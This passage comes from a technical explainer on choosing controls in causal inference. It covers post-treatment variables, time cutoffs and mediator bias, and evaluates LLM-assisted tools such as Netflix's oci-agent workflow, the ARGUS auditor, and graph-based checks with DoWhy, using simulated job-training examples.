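A treatment can also change behaviour before it starts. Suppose the company tells the treated customers on 20 February that they will get free delivery, and each of them postpones one order from February to March. The treatment has then changed February orders, even though they come before the cutoff. A treated customer who placed two orders in February would otherwise have placed three, so controlling for February orders compares that customer with an untreated customer who normally orders less. If, within each group, each extra February order predicts half an extra March order, this control makes the estimated effect half an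 order too high.

Moving the cutoff back to the announcement fixes this. If the company tells everyone about the experiment but doesn't draw the lottery until 1 March, the original cutoff is fine, since nobody could have acted on the result before then.

The rule can also exclude good controls, such as a date of birth that a customer adds to their profile on 10 March. Leaving out age only makes the estimate less precise in a randomised experiment, but leaving out a good control can bias the estimate in an observational study. For example, if schooling affects both enrolment in a training course and pay, but a survey asks about schooling only after the course, a strict time rule excludes a confounder. An analyst could make an exception for traits that were settled before treatment, after checking that the treatment didn't affect who supplied the information.

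A cutoff works only if the dates are reliable. If a database stores only each customer's current membership level, a program that counts the orders gold members placed before entry may use a level the customer reached after entry.

### Controls chosen by a person

Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, describe oci-agent, which Netflix released in June 2026. It is for observational studies, where the choice of controls matters much more than in an experiment. The workflow has four steps:

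1. A human analyst writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the potential confounders.
2. A language model acting as the "actor" turns the plan into a detailed specification and runs it in a prepared notebook, a document that combines code and results.
3. A model acting as the "critic" reviews the output. It gives one of three ratings, from not satisfactory to fully satisfactory, and recommends changes to the specification, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026).
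4. The analyst reads the critic's report and the notebook, and can rerun the code.

Chou and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of controls to people, who may have knowledge of the business that a model lacks. The notebook shows a reviewer which controls the code used, unlike the form in CausalReasoningBenchmark. But if the plan lists a post-treatment variable, the automatic checks are unlikely to detect it.

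One of these checks is for *balance*, meaning that treated and untreated people have similar averages on each control, after weighting if necessary. The largest gap allowed is 0.2 standard deviations. In the training simulation, trained people work one month more on average, a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. An analyst who had listed months employed as a control would fail the check at first. Weighting people to close the gap would satisfy the check, but it would also control for a variable that the training changed, reducing the estimated effect from 1.5 to 0.5.

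Netflix tested the workflow by estimating how using a new type of entertainment affects whether members keep their subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the plan alone, ran a linear regression. With oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. Few members had a realistic chance of using the new product, so the workflow dropped those whose estimated chance was very low or very high. The smaller estimate therefore describes a narrower group, and the true effect is unknown for both groups. Both analyses started from the same listed controls, so the comparison does not test how well either approach chooses controls.

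The tests with known answers have the same limitation. In the most direct one, Chou and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a fixed plan for ten simulated data sets and varied its tools. When it had only the prompt, a small sample and the location of the data file, its answers were unrelated to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten data sets and was more accurate than when it could write its own code.

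They then used disguised data from a real job-training experiment, replacing the experimental control group with people from two national surveys. With the full workflow, the median error was 19% for one survey and 52% for the other. The critic refused to certify the second comparison in 19 of 20 runs because the trained and untrained people were too different. That warning is useful, but it concerns a different problem from controlling for a post-treatment variable. Chou and colleagues don't report planting such a variable in any plan to see whether the critic would object.

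One of their case studies shows why such a test would be worthwhile. Netflix compared the effects of two activities, A and B, on retention. B had a clear positive effect when analysed alone, but the effect shrank and became statistically insignificant once the model included A. Chou and colleagues suggest that part of B's apparent effect reflected its correlation with A. B might also lead members to do more of A, which would make A a mediator. In that case, the joint model could still show whether B adds anything on top of A, which is what Netflix asked, if nothing unmeasured affects both A and retention. But a manager deciding whether to promote B would probably want its total effect.

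Human review will catch such problems only if the reviewer looks for them, and Montgomery and colleagues found that experts often make this mistake themselves. A simple improvement would be to state in the plan, next to each control, the date of its value and why the treatment could not have changed it.

### An auditor that reads the study

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system from the CAUSALVERIFY group for auditing studies that use difference-in-differences. It divides each study into eleven topics, such as parallel trends, anticipation and specification. For each topic, software searches the paper for relevant passages and a language model judges whether they support the assumption. ARGUS then rates the risk as low, medium or high, or returns "unknown" if it finds no relevant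 passage.

It does look for bad controls, under specification. In a study of how a carbon price affects emissions, for example, the amount of coal burned would be a bad control, because burning less coal is one way the policy works.

To test ARGUS, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short environmental-policy study with no known flaws, then planted eleven flaws in it, one at a time, including a bad control. ARGUS, using GPT-4o, detected eight. The three it missed consisted of deleted evidence, so it found nothing to judge. When the model read the whole text for each topic instead of selected passages, it detected all eleven.

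False alarms make this result less impressive. In a larger test with 33 planted flaws, ARGUS rated specification as a medium risk in the unflawed study in two of three runs, so a reader could not have used a medium specification rating to tell whether the study had a bad control. Changing the model can make the problem worse. With Claude Opus 4.8, ARGUS detected all 22 flaws written into the text, but in 18 of those cases it had already flagged the same topic in the unflawed study.

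Real papers were harder for ARGUS, which returned "unknown" for about 40% of its assessments of 26 economics papers. None of these papers evaluated a climate policy in the narrow sense. Two human readers also rated the risks in five of the papers. ARGUS gave a rating in 33 of the 55 cases, and 25 of its ratings were more severe than the readers' agreed rating, while none were less severe.

ARGUS assesses only what the paper reports. If the quota study had said only that its controls were "lagged by one year", a model might have accepted them, and the text might not have included the countries' adoption dates. ARGUS seems most useful for giving a reviewer a list of passages to check. Its anticipation topic also covers a weakness of time cutoffs, because it compares the date a policy was announced with the date it took effect.

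### Checking the controls against a graph

Someone who can draw the causal graph can reject a bad adjustment set without a language model. The dagitty program can list every valid set for the graph. DoWhy, an open-source Python library, uses the graph to estimate the effect and then runs tests on the estimate.

Both tools accept whatever arrows the user supplies. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy*, give an example where the true effect is 10 and all of it passes through a mediator. An analyst who draws the mediator as a confounder gets an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Sharma and colleagues suggest running the analysis under both graphs, which shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of graph but not which graph is right.

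A language model could draw the graph, though with mixed reliability. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a model chose the right direction for an arrow 93.3% of the time, but judged correctly whether an arrow existed only 66.4% of the time. The first figure is encouraging because direction distinguishes a confounder from a mediator, but if errors were independent, the model would have only a 50% chance of getting all ten directions right in a graph with ten arrows. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns that a set of controls taken from an inferred graph may be invalid "without the user realizing", and develops methods that allow for errors in the graph when choosing controls.

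If the graph is right, checking each answer against it works better than asking a model many times and taking the most common answer. In Pearl's graph, four two-variable sets were valid, while controlling for X2 alone was wrong. Suppose ten of 16 answers are valid but divided among the four sets, and the other six all name X2 alone. The wrong set wins the vote, although a graph check would reject it. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) argues for checking each proposed set for this reason. It also notes that the grader released with one benchmark did not enforce the ban on descendants of the treatment. Such a grader could accept controlling for months employed in the training simulation, because the simulation has no back-door path to block.

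DoWhy's tests of the finished estimate don't solve the problem either. The table shows what several checks would find in the simulation if an analyst wrongly controlled for months employed. It includes oci-agent's two checks, four of DoWhy's and two that use the lottery. One of these uses "earlier earnings", which here means a score equal to ambition plus random noise.

| Check | Result | Warning? |
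|---|---|---|
| Is each person's estimated chance of training between 0.1 and 0.9? | Yes, for over 99% | No |
| After weighting, do the groups have similar months employed? | Yes | No |
| Replace training with a random variable | Effect near 0 | No |
| Replace earnings with a random variable | Effect near 0 | No |
| Add a random control | Still about 0.5 | No |
| Use a random half of the data | Still about 0.5 | No |
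| Replace later earnings with earlier earnings | "Effect" of −0.5 | Yes |
| Estimate training's effect on months employed | 1.0 | Yes |

Training can't have changed earlier earnings, and the lottery made the groups alike, so the −0.5 gap must come from controlling for months employed. Montgomery and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared respondents' own ideology in the judge experiment. This check detects collider bias but misses the bias from controlling for a pure mediator. If ambition didn't affect months employed, the gap in earlier earnings would be zero, but the estimated effect of training would still be 1 instead of 1.5.

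### Testing whether the treatment changes a control

The last check in the table is the most direct one for a randomised experiment. It treats the proposed control as an outcome and compares its average in the two groups. A clear difference is good evidence that the variable is post-treatment, but not conclusive. If an analyst tests 25 variables that all precede the lottery, about one will differ significantly by chance, so the analyst should check a variable's date before dropping it.

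As with exclusions, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the treatment left the control variable unchanged, because the experiment may be too small to detect a change. With 200 people in the simulation and training that adds only 0.3 months of work, the test would miss the change about two times in three. The total effect would be 1.15, but controlling for months of work would give an estimate of 0.85, about a quarter too low.

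A treatment can also move different people in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people are trained and 100 are not, and half of each group is ambitious. Without training, 25 of the 50 ambitious people and 25 of the 50 others find jobs. The course helps ambitious people and discourages the rest, so with training the numbers are 40 and 10. Fifty people in each group have jobs, so the test finds no difference in employment. Yet 80% of the trained people with jobs are ambitious, compared with 50% of the untrained people with jobs. If ambition adds $4,000 to earnings, comparing only people with jobs overstates the effect of the course on their pay by $1,200. Adding employment to a simple regression on the full sample would do no harm here, because the opposite error among people without jobs would cancel this one, but dropping those people from the sample removes the cancellation.

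In observational data, testing whether a variable differs between the treated and untreated groups can't distinguish good controls from bad ones, because confounders usually differ too. An analyst who dropped every variable that differed would lose earnings before the course, the most important control in a study of job training. A variable that the treatment changed can also show no difference. For example, if the course adds a month of work for people who would otherwise have worked a month less than everyone else, both groups will have worked the same number of months.
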